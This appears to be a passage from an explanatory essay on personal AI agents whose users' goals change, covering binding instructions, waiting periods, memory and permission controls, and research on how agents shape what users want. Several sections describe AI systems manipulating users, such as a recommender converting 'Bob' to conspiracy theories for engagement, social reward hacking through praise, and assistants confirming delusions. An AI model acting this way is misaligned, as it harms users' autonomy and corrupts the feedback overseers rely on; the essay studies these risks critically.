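Here uᵢ(o) is the value that self i gives outcome o, and wᵢ is that self's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose Ruth's director offers her a two-year post with calls on three evenings a week, and her selves rate the two choices out of 10. For simplicity, the future Ruth is the same whichever she chooses.

| | Accept the post | Decline it |
|---|---|---|
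| Ruth before the birth | 8 | 2 |
| Ruth now | 3 | 7 |
| Ruth in five years, with a child at school | 6 | 5 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Ruth should decline if most of the weight is on the present, and accept if more of it is on the past. The answer therefore depends on the weights, which are what the disagreement was about. Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's framework as a significant step forward but raise two further difficulties. If Ruth reassesses the weights at every decision, her plans may be inconsistent. Her present rating may also already include concern for her future self, in which case the average counts that concern twice.

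The average is still useful for finding where a disagreement lies. If the answer stays the same under any plausible weights, the agent can recommend it with some confidence. If the answer depends on the weights, as it does here, the agent shouldn't choose them itself. It can tell Ruth that the post suits the plans she had before the birth, would mean missing bedtimes for the next two years, and might look attractive again later. She can then decide how much each of those matters.

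### When to hold someone to an earlier instruction

People have long made requests like Alice's first one. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A Ulysses contract is a similar arrangement, in which a person binds their later self. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people enforce rules on themselves, for instance when they try to stop smoking. Discussing his work, Carroll and colleagues note that people who can't keep to a plan alone often ask someone else to hold them to it. A personal agent could do this for them.

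In Pettigrew's example, at 1 p.m. he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he would rather not log on at all than stay for thirty. He knows that by 1.05 he will want to stay for the full thirty. If he has no way to make himself leave after five minutes, his best choice is to stay off. If he can install an app that logs him out then, he gets what he wanted, minus any trouble or expense from the app. By 1.31 he again has the preferences he had at 1 p.m.

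That return to the earlier preference makes the binding easy to accept, because the man approves of it before and after and objects only in between. Parenthood is different because the new preferences last. So an agent has a stronger case for holding Alice to her instruction if she is usually glad the next morning that it refused. It could ask her then, when she isn't hungry. If she is still annoyed, she may really have changed her mind.

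An agent should treat an instruction as binding only if the user said that it should survive her later objections. Alice said so, but Ruth's "book the cheapest fare" is just a rule that she can replace by stating another. The later wish should also be of the kind the user had in mind when she gave the instruction. Alice's instruction probably wasn't meant to cover cases where her doctor tells her that her health problem has gone, or where she suddenly needs sugar for a medical reason.

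Without limits like these, binding instructions lock people into their old goals. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to resolute choice, the view that a rational person picks the best plan by her present preferences and then follows it to the letter. Someone who made a plan for her whole life could never act on a new preference, and he asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have that much control. Suppose that before the birth Ruth had told her agent, "If I ever ask you to send a resignation letter, wait a week." That would protect her from a decision made on one bad evening. If she had told it, "Never let me give up on the senior job," she would have been held to a goal she chose before she could imagine her life after the birth.

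### What a waiting period changes

With the week's delay, Ruth can still resign, but not on impulse. This matters because of present bias, which led Ruth to book a swim and then cancel it. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers someone who values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its size and can have either 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday he plans to wait for the 30, because it is worth 10 to him and the 16 is worth 8, but on Tuesday he takes the 16.

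A waiting period forces him to choose earlier. If he has to decide n days before the smaller reward x arrives, he will hold out for the 30 when

30/(n + 2) > x/(n + 1), which means n > (2x − 30)/(30 − x)

The more tempting the early reward, the longer the notice he needs:

| Early reward, against 30 a day later | Notice needed for him to hold out |
|---|---|
| 16 | just over 3.4 hours |
| 18 | just over 12 hours |
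| 20 | just over 1 day |
| 25 | just over 4 days |

Now suppose he has really changed his mind about the later reward and values it at 12 instead of 30. He will then prefer the earlier reward, worth 16, however far ahead he chooses. The waiting period stops him from acting on an impulse but only delays a real change of mind, so the agent doesn't have to work out which it is dealing with.

Alice's assistant could therefore agree to lift her ban one day after she asks. A request made at nine in the evening wouldn't get her a burger that night, so she would have little reason to make it unless she wanted the ban gone on ordinary days as well. If she did, she would wait only one day, whereas a ban she could never lift might go on being wrong for years. The delay also doesn't require anyone to judge which Alice is the real one. The Russian left himself a way out too, but it depended on his wife's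 consent, and she felt she had no right to make that judgement.

Asking Alice to confirm on the second evening, just as she is getting hungry, could defeat the purpose of the wait because she would be tempted again. The assistant would do better to ask at breakfast. The length of the wait should suit the impulse. A day may be enough for a burger craving, while anger about a job can last for several. The model also assumes that impatience follows one simple formula, so the table shows the general pattern but is not a guide to exact settings.

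Delay is also wrong for some requests. When Ruth asks for her evenings back, each day of waiting may make her miss a bedtime, and she never asked for protection against that wish. A user should also be able to take authority away from her agent immediately, because if she has to wait for permission to stop it, she has lost control of it. This limits how firmly an agent can hold a user to an earlier decision. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to a plan if its user can't switch it off. But Alice should be able to switch hers off, and she can always walk to the burger bar, so its refusal only adds some effort and reminds her of her reasons, which may be all she wanted.

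### Good help without a best answer

The simplest policy is to do whatever the user asked for most recently. It is easy to understand and respects her right to change her mind, and it is probably the right default for most of what Ruth's agent does. But it would prevent Alice from binding herself at all, even though she chose her first instruction as freely as her second. It would also accept the latest request as genuine even when the agent's own influence had produced it.

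Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that is best for everyone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might make acceptable trade-offs. People help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, and societies make collective decisions even though social choice theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet every reasonable demand.

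The logic of this reply is sound. An agent can rule out terrible policies, such as keeping Derek miserable for the rest of his life, without a complete theory of the self or knowing which of the remaining policies is best. The comparison with friends is less reassuring. A friend who talks Alice out of a burger does it once, in the open, and she can argue back. An agent may apply the same judgement to every meal for years, and she may not notice. The paper offers no evidence about how often people would accept an agent's trade-offs. Its examples are small invented models in which the agent already knows every state the person could reach, and Carroll and colleagues leave tests with real human data to future work. Such tests would have to ask the same people before, during and after a change, because asking only at the end would favour an agent that had persuaded them.

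Their strictest objective may work better as a starting point than as a complete rule. Before Ruth's agent weighs her career against her family, it can look for an option that both the ambitious Ruth and the parent would prefer to the present arrangement. Moving the American office's calls to 2 p.m. would free her evenings and keep her in the running for the job. If the office refuses, no option suits both, and the agent should tell her plainly what she would give up either way and leave the choice to her.

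## When the agent influences what its user wants

Suppose Ruth's agent has spent a year suggesting management courses and praising her whenever she takes a late call. At the next review, the agent asks whether she still wants the senior job, and she says she wants it more than ever. If the agent's suggestions and praise produced that answer, the agent has only measured its own effect on her, even though it asked the right question and recorded her answer correctly.

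Ruth may not know this has happened. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies how AI tools handle users' intentions, describes "induced" intents, where users who keep accepting a system's suggestions come to believe the ideas were their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember whether they created something with or without AI.

People can be wrong about their preferences even when nobody has influenced them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they preferred help with. So Ruth's account of why she wants the job is weak evidence about whether the agent influenced her.

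### Influence and its missing baseline

To say that the agent influenced Ruth, one has to say what she would have wanted otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with one that does nothing. If θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the person's successive states, including her preferences, beliefs and moods, an agent with policy π influences her when

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

Each side of the comparison gives the probability of every course Ruth's states could take. It uses probabilities because people also change for ordinary reasons, such as becoming a parent. If Ruth had a 20% chance of losing interest in the senior job by autumn without the agent and a 5% chance with it, the agent has influenced her, even if she would have kept her interest either way. Influence in this sense need not be intended or harmful, so the definition also covers an agent that helps her discover a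 love of swimming.

The right-hand side is hard to observe because it concerns a year without an agent, and Ruth had one. Carroll and colleagues assume for their analysis that this baseline exists. They advise more caution about influence when the baseline is especially hard to determine.

Researchers can estimate the baseline for groups by assigning people at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some participants chat with Replika and others do something that didn't involve AI, and monitored them to make sure they kept to it daily. In an earlier study, the control group used AI and the internet as they normally would, so the study tested the effect of extra chatbot use, not of AI as such. A third design takes a system away from people who already use it. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American election, in which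 losing access to Facebook reduced political polarisation and raised reported well-being. But someone who gives up a system after ten years may still differ from the person she would have been if she had never used it.

Group results don't show whether an agent influenced a particular person either. If 30% of people with an agent still wanted a senior job after a year, compared with 20% of those without one, the agent would account for the difference, but nobody could tell whether Ruth was one of the people it had affected. Finding no difference could also be misleading, since an agent that pushed half its users towards work and half towards home might leave the average unchanged.

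The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. One could compare Ruth's agent with no agent, with a human assistant, or with software that only carries out orders. The same encouragement might look like a large influence against one baseline and a small one against another.

### When changing the user pays

An agent can influence its user even when it gains nothing by doing so. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes how users and chatbots change each other over time, partly because users learn what a chatbot does badly and work around it. If Ruth's agent is good at finding courses and poor at finding childminders, she may ask it more questions about her career, and so spend more time thinking about her career.

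Some objectives also reward an agent for changing its user. Take Bob, whom the system in Carroll and colleagues' example can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He gives the same scores as Diana did for her trainer's nudges: −100 for the first exposure, +100 for each later one, and 10 for each step that leaves the original Bob alone. Under the real-time objective, which adds up the scores he gives at the time, constant exposure over H steps earns

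−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

and leaving him alone earns 10H.

| Steps the system plans for | Show conspiracy theories every time | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, the system does better by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. This does not depend on any view about the theories or any intent to deceive. A company that measured only Bob's satisfaction would see one low score followed by a series of very high ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks and other forms of engagement as they occur.

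They also prove a more general result about a person with two possible states. The effect of every action is certain, only the agent's influence can move her from the first state to the second, and she can never return. (Bob doesn't quite fit, because he recovers if the system leaves him alone for a step.) If her long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her, because the loss happens once and the gain recurs at every later step. If the change lost 1,000 points through annoyance and then gained one point a day, the gains would make up for the loss in under three years, and people may well keep a personal agent for longer than that.

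The theorem describes the best policy for one objective and doesn't show that any existing agent has found such a policy. But it gives reason to doubt that a user's dislike of being changed will protect her, because that dislike only lengthens the time before the change produces a net gain.

One remedy is to make the agent plan less far ahead. With a horizon of one step, the system would leave Bob alone. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes many steps, which includes teaching a difficult idea as well as slow manipulation. But the agent would then ignore harm that comes later, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of a misleading headline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader scores an honest headline at 5 every day. He scores a misleading one at 8 today, but everything the system recommends afterwards at 2. An agent with a one-step horizon would choose the misleading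 headline.

| Days the system plans for | Misleading headline first | Honest headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

A system that planned one day at a time would choose the misleading headline, while one that planned for three days would not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But planning three steps ahead causes the trouble in Bob's case, so no single horizon is safe for both him and the reader. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to weigh the risks separately for each use.

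### Why asking again may not help

Another remedy is to relearn the user's preferences at regular intervals. Carroll and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a user whom the system has already changed may ask to stay that way.

Suppose engineers retrain Bob's system after his third exposure. Bob is now a believer, who scores more conspiracy theories at +100 and a step without them at −100. The retrained system learns these scores correctly and keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob later recovered his old views by chance, the system would push him back into belief, because it would still be optimizing for the believer's scores until the next retraining. Even if each retraining were accurate, it would capture only the preferences that the system had produced in Bob.

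A review of Ruth's goals can still catch changes that the agent didn't cause, such as those that followed the birth of her child. To catch its own influence, the agent needs evidence that it hasn't shaped, such as what she wrote about her career before she started using the agent. An old statement shouldn't overrule her present one, since she may have good reasons for changing her mind. But if the two differ greatly, she could compare them and ask herself what led to the change.

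### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. A language model rated each risk from none to severe, and in a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The model also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret.

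| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for all moral judgement | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

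The middle row is the closest to a change of goals, and its last entry is a null result. Sharma and colleagues don't treat it as evidence that such changes never happen. Their method finds actual harm only when the user shows it in the same conversation, so it would miss someone whose values had shifted without her noticing. They also examined each conversation separately, so a year of small suggestions to Ruth would appear as several hundred harmless exchanges.

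The risks were more common in the parts of life that a personal agent deals with. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% in software development. Users usually invited the influence by asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and they rarely challenged the answer. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later said things like "it wasn't me".

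In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion. When there were signs of actual harm, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, but distorted actions and value judgements got much worse ratings, often from people who had expressed regret. Approval therefore seems to miss harm that users don't notice, as it does with Bob. We can't tell from the ratings whether the same users would have liked a more careful answer more.

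Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would encourage such answers. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. Picking answers this way hardly changed the share that took over the user's judgement. So they found no sign that this preference model strongly favours such answers, or that training with it would make them rarer. The test covered single answers, so it doesn't address the long horizons in Carroll and colleagues' theorem.

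Controlled experiments can separate an assistant's effect on people from the traits of the people who use it. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people checked an assistant's advice less after answering its questions. This is good evidence of an unnoticed change in reliance, but the experiment covered only a single session and concerned what people accepted, not what they wanted from life.

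### Requirements that come from the assistant

An agent can shape a user's goal while helping with it. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced this in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They split each goal into an outcome and a set of checkable requirements. If Ruth plans a holiday, the outcome might be a week in Spain, and the requirements might include a cot in the room and no dawn flights. They then used language models to identify who introduced each requirement and which earlier remarks prompted it. If the agent asks whether the baby needs a cot and Ruth says "yes, find one", she has created the requirement under the agent's indirect influence.

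The models accounted for only 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping. They seldom set the overall aim, but contributed more as the goals became more specific. Kim and colleagues also compared ordinary chats with sessions in which people worked alongside autonomous agents:

| Share of requirements that the AI created | Chat | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
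| Planning | 38% | 18% |

This is somewhat reassuring, since the agents that acted most independently added the fewest requirements. But the two sets of conversations came from different sources, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. The count also leaves out indirect influence. The researchers examined 30 requirements that users had created under an assistant's influence, and 60% followed something the assistant had supplied, such as a draft. An agent that works between conversations can supply a great deal. If Ruth woke up to a five-year career plan she hadn't asked for, she might spend half an hour improving it without considering whether she wanted one.

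Ten people then saw an analysis of their own conversations, and their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. They may have been correcting a mistake, or they may have deferred to the analysis, which another AI system had produced. On average, though, they rated its match with their own perception above 4 out of 5. The study covers single tasks, so it shows how an assistant can add to a plan but gives no direct evidence about overarching goals.

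*How Systems Treat Intent* proposes that systems record who introduced each intention. Ruth's goal record could show that the agent suggested the management course in May and that she accepted it a week later. At a review, she could then give more attention to the goals that began with the agent. The record wouldn't show which of them to drop, because a goal the agent suggested can still be her own, just as many people's careers are their own even though someone else suggested them. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted image editing, participants said that the AI's suggestions had influenced their thinking but still regarded their later decisions as their own.

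### Companions over weeks and months

Studies of AI companions follow people for longer, and their results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person, but the two people had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, students given a companion designed for well-being improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who weren't given the app.

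Sustained use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that it predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. This link could partly reflect who becomes a heavy user. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) notes that loneliness and poor relationships often come before a stronger attachment to AI.

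All these outcomes concern how people felt and how much they saw of others. If Ruth's agent left her less lonely in the evenings, she might care less about seeing friends, or she might have more energy for them. A measure of loneliness wouldn't show which had happened, so researchers running a trial of personal agents would also need to ask people about their goals, before they start using the agent and again months later.

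### Two proposed standards

Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for fitting an AI system to a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other. In their view, a relationship with an AI system can change both what the person wants and how she judges the system's performance. Feedback from someone who has grown fond of her agent is therefore a poor check on it. One form of failure they describe is social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Ruth's agent would be doing this if it praised her late calls because praise got it better ratings.

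Kirk and colleagues' standard consists mainly of questions for the designer to answer. Should the agent give the user what she wants now, or challenge her to become what she wants to be? How can she make her own choices when the agent keeps shaping her preferences? How much companionship should it offer, given that this might replace her human relationships? They connect these questions with competence, autonomy and relatedness, which psychologists regard as basic needs. They don't specify how much influence is too much, and they call for studies of real people using AI in ordinary settings.

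Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment goes further towards a test. It accepts that an agent will change its user, and sets conditions that the change has to meet:

| Condition | What it asks | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The agent shouldn't set her wants, goals and values against one another | It doesn't promote late calls that undermine the family life she is working for |
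| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she shouldn't wish that things had gone another way that was readily available | A year later, she is glad she took the course |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from the baseline | Her career doesn't crowd out everything else within a month |
| Epistemic integrity | The agent shouldn't add to factual errors behind her preferences | It doesn't exaggerate her chance of promotion |
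| Empowerment under uncertainty | When her goals are unclear, the agent should keep her options open | It reminds her of the deadline for requesting part-time hours |

Reflective endorsement can't work alone, because the person looking back is the one the agent may have changed. The believing Bob would endorse everything that had happened to him. His case would fail on epistemic integrity if he had come to believe things that were false, and probably on bounded influence as well. Ruth's case is harder because the agent could make her more ambitious without telling her anything untrue, so judging it depends almost entirely on bounded influence.

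Kanwal and Tran express that limit as

Σ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

where Δₜ is the distance between the preferences she is expected to have at time t with the agent and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. B is the total allowance and δ the most allowed at any one time. They intend δ as a limit on speed, but since Δₜ measures the whole gap at that moment, it actually caps how far apart the two can ever be. The total also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the agent raised the weight Ruth gives to her health by 0.05 and it stayed there, 20 months would use up an allowance of 1, even if she was delighted. A designer might do better to limit new movement each month and count each change once.

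The paper leaves open the values of B and δ, the choice of baseline, and how to measure preferences. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose existing preferences come from something like addiction, since leaving those preferences alone could do more harm than intervening. They present their conditions as one possible set, to serve as a framework for later experiments.

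### Teachers, therapists and manipulation

One objection to any limit on influence is that it would forbid some of the best help people get. Good teachers change what their pupils care about, and therapists change what their clients fear. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran point to public health campaigns, which try to change people's taste for smoking. Scores alone can't distinguish these cases from Bob's, as the comparison with Diana showed.

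The objection is a good argument against banning influence, but it doesn't show that an agent deserves the trust people give a teacher. Sharma and colleagues discuss doctors, who control both a patient's prescriptions and much of what she understands about her own health. The medical profession recognizes that doctors can abuse this power, so it trains them in ethics and upholds a principle of patient autonomy. A school course ends, and other adults can see its results. But a personal agent may advise Ruth in private for years on behalf of a company that earns more if she keeps using it.

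The first thing to check is what the user asked for. Kirk and colleagues think an agent may use sound arguments and evidence to help a user change if she has sought that help. If Ruth asks her agent to help her become more confident at work, it can encourage her to apply for promotion. If she has only asked it to manage her diary, encouraging her for a year to seek promotion goes beyond what she agreed to.

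Another test is whether the influence would still work if the agent explained it, because a user can't judge influence that depends on concealment. The agent could tell Ruth, "I've mentioned this course twice because you told me in May that you wanted a promotion," and she could weigh that reason and reject it. If it told her that it praised late calls because she then gave it better ratings, the praise would probably stop working.

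The agent should also present the case against its own suggestion, including the bedtimes Ruth would miss. Sharma and colleagues' scale rates an assistant as posing no risk to a user's value judgements when it offers several perspectives and helps her clarify her own. Ruth should remain able to choose differently afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an agent could achieve everything Ruth asked for and still reduce her control if she gradually lost the ability to set a different goal.

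As a rough experiment, the agent could stop mentioning Ruth's career for six weeks, and she could then write down what she wants before it raises the subject again. If her interest had faded, the agent had probably been sustaining it. That alone wouldn't prove manipulation, because Diana might also stop exercising if her trainer stopped reminding her. The two cases would differ if Diana asked for the reminders back, for the reason she gave when she hired the trainer, while Ruth was relieved that hers had stopped.

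## How users keep control over months and years

If Ruth finds that her interest in the senior job came mostly from her agent's encouragement, she needs a way to stop the agent from pursuing the job. She could correct its memory, withdraw a permission, cancel tasks it has already started, or move to another agent. These controls act on different parts of the system, so she may need several of them.

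### Seeing, editing and deleting memory

The main assistants all let people look at what they have stored and change it. OpenAI, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and Microsoft describe most of the controls below, which apply to personal accounts in late 2026 and can vary by plan and region:

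| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See what it remembers | A summary and, on some accounts, a list of saved memories | A list of topics to open and read | A list of saved information | Ask "What do you know about me?" |
| Change one item | Edit it or type a correction | Edit the topic or ask in a chat | Edit the entry | Ask Copilot to remember or forget it |
| Delete a chat | Saved memories made from it can remain | Memories made from it remain | Copies that human reviewers have seen remain | Copilot stops using that chat to personalise answers |
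| Switch memory off | Past chats remain and can produce new memories later | The user chooses to pause memory or erase it | The user can switch off saved information and chat history separately | Copilot forgets its memories, but past chats remain |

Switching off memory can have different effects in two products from the same company. In the personal version of Copilot, it makes Copilot forget what it had remembered. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, it only stops Copilot from applying saved memories, according to Microsoft, and they stay in storage until the user deletes them. The effect of a control can also change over time. Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory, but under the new one, the memories stay.

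A deleted goal can also come back if the user keeps the chats that mention it. Suppose Ruth turns off ChatGPT's memory to remove its notes about evening meetings, but keeps her old chats. If she turns memory on again, ChatGPT may make new notes from those chats. She can prevent this by deleting the chats. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Google keeps Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even when the user has switched off the setting that saves them. It also keeps chats its human reviewers have read for up to three years after the user deletes her activity, according to Google's privacy hub, as quoted by Notebookcheck. Google disconnects these reviewed chats from the user's account first. The retained chats are a privacy problem for Ruth, but they won't make her agent accept a 7 p.m. call. Leftover data affects an agent's alignment only if the agent can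 still read it, as with a saved memory that remains after its chat is deleted.

Automatic deletion is a crude way to clear out stale information because it goes by age alone. By default, Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months, and users can change this to three months, 36 months or never. Information that is still current gets deleted too, so Ruth's message about the nursery would be lost. Switching off the saved history altogether also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Calendar and several other apps, and a personal agent could do little without them.

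Pausing memory can preserve an outdated goal. When a user pauses Claude's memory, Claude keeps the existing memories, but conversations during the pause are never added, even after the user turns memory back on. If Ruth paused memory when she became pregnant and resumed it a year later, it would still describe her goals from before the pregnancy.

Users have less control when their employer owns the account. When an organisation's owner switches off Claude's memory, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organisation. Owners can't open an individual's memories in the settings, but administrators can export them.

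### What people want an assistant to forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including health, money, family, career plans and feelings of inadequacy. The same subject can be harmless in one form and sensitive in another. Someone might let an assistant remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job. The researchers recruited only people who had experienced this kind of incident, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

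They then gave 15 people a prototype assistant with ordinary memory settings and asked them to deal with something they didn't want it to remember. Only three found the memory settings. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant deleted both the conversation and the memories to "cover my bases", but still didn't know whether the assistant could use what they had written. Memory settings that most people can't find give them little protection, even if the settings work well.

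In a second version of the prototype, called FENCE, users chose in advance which of the 15 categories to protect, and the system kept any conversation in those categories out of memory. Twelve of the 15 participants found its behaviour easier to understand than the ordinary version's, but it didn't clearly reduce their mental effort. The sessions lasted about an hour and used invented situations, so they don't show how people would manage the rules over months.

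Rules like these can also make it harder for an agent to stay aligned, because the categories people want to protect are often the ones that reveal a change of goals. FENCE protects all 15 categories by default. Ruth's message about the baby and the nursery would probably count as family information, so the agent would use it to find a nursery and then keep it out of memory. In the autumn it would still accept evening calls. She could get round this by giving the agent the rule "no calls after six" without the reason. The agent would then decline those calls, but it would have no reason to reconsider her dawn flights.

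Drawing on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and other virtual characters, Guo, He and Quan (2026) suggest in *Before Bringing It Up* dividing permission more finely, so that a user can separately allow an agent to keep a piece of information, use it in a particular setting, and mention it. Ruth might let her agent remember that she has a child and use that to decline calls, but forbid it to mention the child to her director. Users' preferences will differ. One interviewee wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what it kept.

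When another participant asked for something iced, the companion reminded the user not to have anything cold. It had remembered an earlier preference correctly but applied it against a choice the user had just made. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional-support companion for 14 days and found that it sometimes forgot their corrections or repeated its advice. Over the same period, participants wrote shorter messages but rated the conversations as more helpful. If Ruth also wrote less as she grew more satisfied, her agent would have less evidence of any change in her goals.

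### Permissions that run out

Ruth can edit her agent's memory to change what it thinks she wants, and set permissions to limit what it can do if it is wrong. A standing permission should have a defined scope, a spending limit, and an end date. For example, Ruth might allow her agent to book train tickets for work trips within Britain, at up to £150 a ticket and £400 a month, until 31 March.

The monthly limit matters more than the limit on each ticket, because an agent that misread her diary could buy ten tickets at £149 without breaking the second rule. With a monthly limit and an end date, the most she can lose is

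maximum loss = monthly limit × months until the permission ends

If she grants the permission for three months, that is £1,200. Without an end date there is no maximum.

An expiry date also protects a user who has forgotten that she gave a permission. The permission ends without anyone having to act, whereas a scheduled review helps only if somebody holds it. This would have helped Ruth, whose permission for her agent to accept evening invitations dates from before her child was born. A permission can also expire at an event, such as the end of her maternity leave.

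Letting a permission expire can harm a user who still needs it. If her agent's authority to pay the nursery ran out while she was in hospital, she could lose the place. The agent should therefore ask about renewal well before an essential permission ends. The question should be specific, such as whether she still wants to take calls at bedtime, because people can start pressing a "renew" button out of habit.

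Where a limit is enforced also matters. If Ruth writes "never spend more than £400" in her instructions, the model has to remember the rule and interpret it correctly. A payment card with a £400 cap blocks any payment that would exceed the cap, whatever the model does.

### Logs, undo, pausing and leaving

A useful log links each action to the permission and goal behind it. If an entry read "Accepted 7 p.m. call; permission given two years ago; goal: senior job", Ruth could see that she had given the permission before her child was born. The log should come from the calendar, the bank and the other tools, because an agent's own summary can leave out the important part. She also needs a history of changes to the goal record. OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans. In workplace accounts, Anthropic logs when an owner switches memory on or off, but not when a member edits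 a memory.

Whether a user can undo an agent's action depends on the action. The agent can withdraw from a meeting with a short apology, but it can't make someone unread an email. British law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not flights or hotel rooms for particular dates, which are what an agent that books travel buys. When an action is hard to reverse, a delay beforehand is more useful than an undo button. Undoing an action also leaves its cause in place. If Ruth cancels tonight's call but doesn't withdraw her agent's permission to accept calls, the agent will accept the next one.

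A pause should stop new actions and scheduled tasks but leave the record intact, so that Ruth can look into a problem without losing her settings. Pausing memory alone may not stop a scheduled task. Pausing the agent also doesn't stop arrangements set up elsewhere, such as the standing order for her savings.

As a last resort, users can switch to another assistant. Anthropic and Google both let people bring memories from other assistants, mostly by copying text. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user prompts her old assistant to list every stored memory, in her own words where possible and with the date it was saved, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google's *Make the switch* describes a similar procedure for Gemini, in which the old assistant produces a summary. Copying text does not recreate permissions or scheduled tasks.

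The move could change which of Ruth's goals the agent serves. Anthropic warns that imports are experimental and that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so the import might keep her wish for a senior job but lose her wish to be at home for bedtime. A complete copy would keep both, but it would also bring along goals she no longer has. The dates would help her find these old entries, and a good time to delete them is just before she pastes the text.

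### How users give up control without deciding to

An exception can turn into a rule. Long and Chilton give the example of a traveller whose company payment account is unavailable. The traveller tells the agent, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." On the next trip the agent proposes the same card, and the traveller accepts because it is convenient. After several trips, the agent uses the personal card by default. The traveller now lends the company money before every trip and has to claim it back, although nobody chose that arrangement.

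After several good bookings, the traveller may also start reading only the summary and tell the agent to book any flight under $400 without asking. That rule limits the price but doesn't specify which card to use. Long and Chilton think more trust and less checking are improvements only if they match what the agent can do. The agent could help by saying how long a choice lasts, for example that it will use the personal card for this booking only. Long and Chilton's paper relies on invented cases and has no data on how often such habits form.

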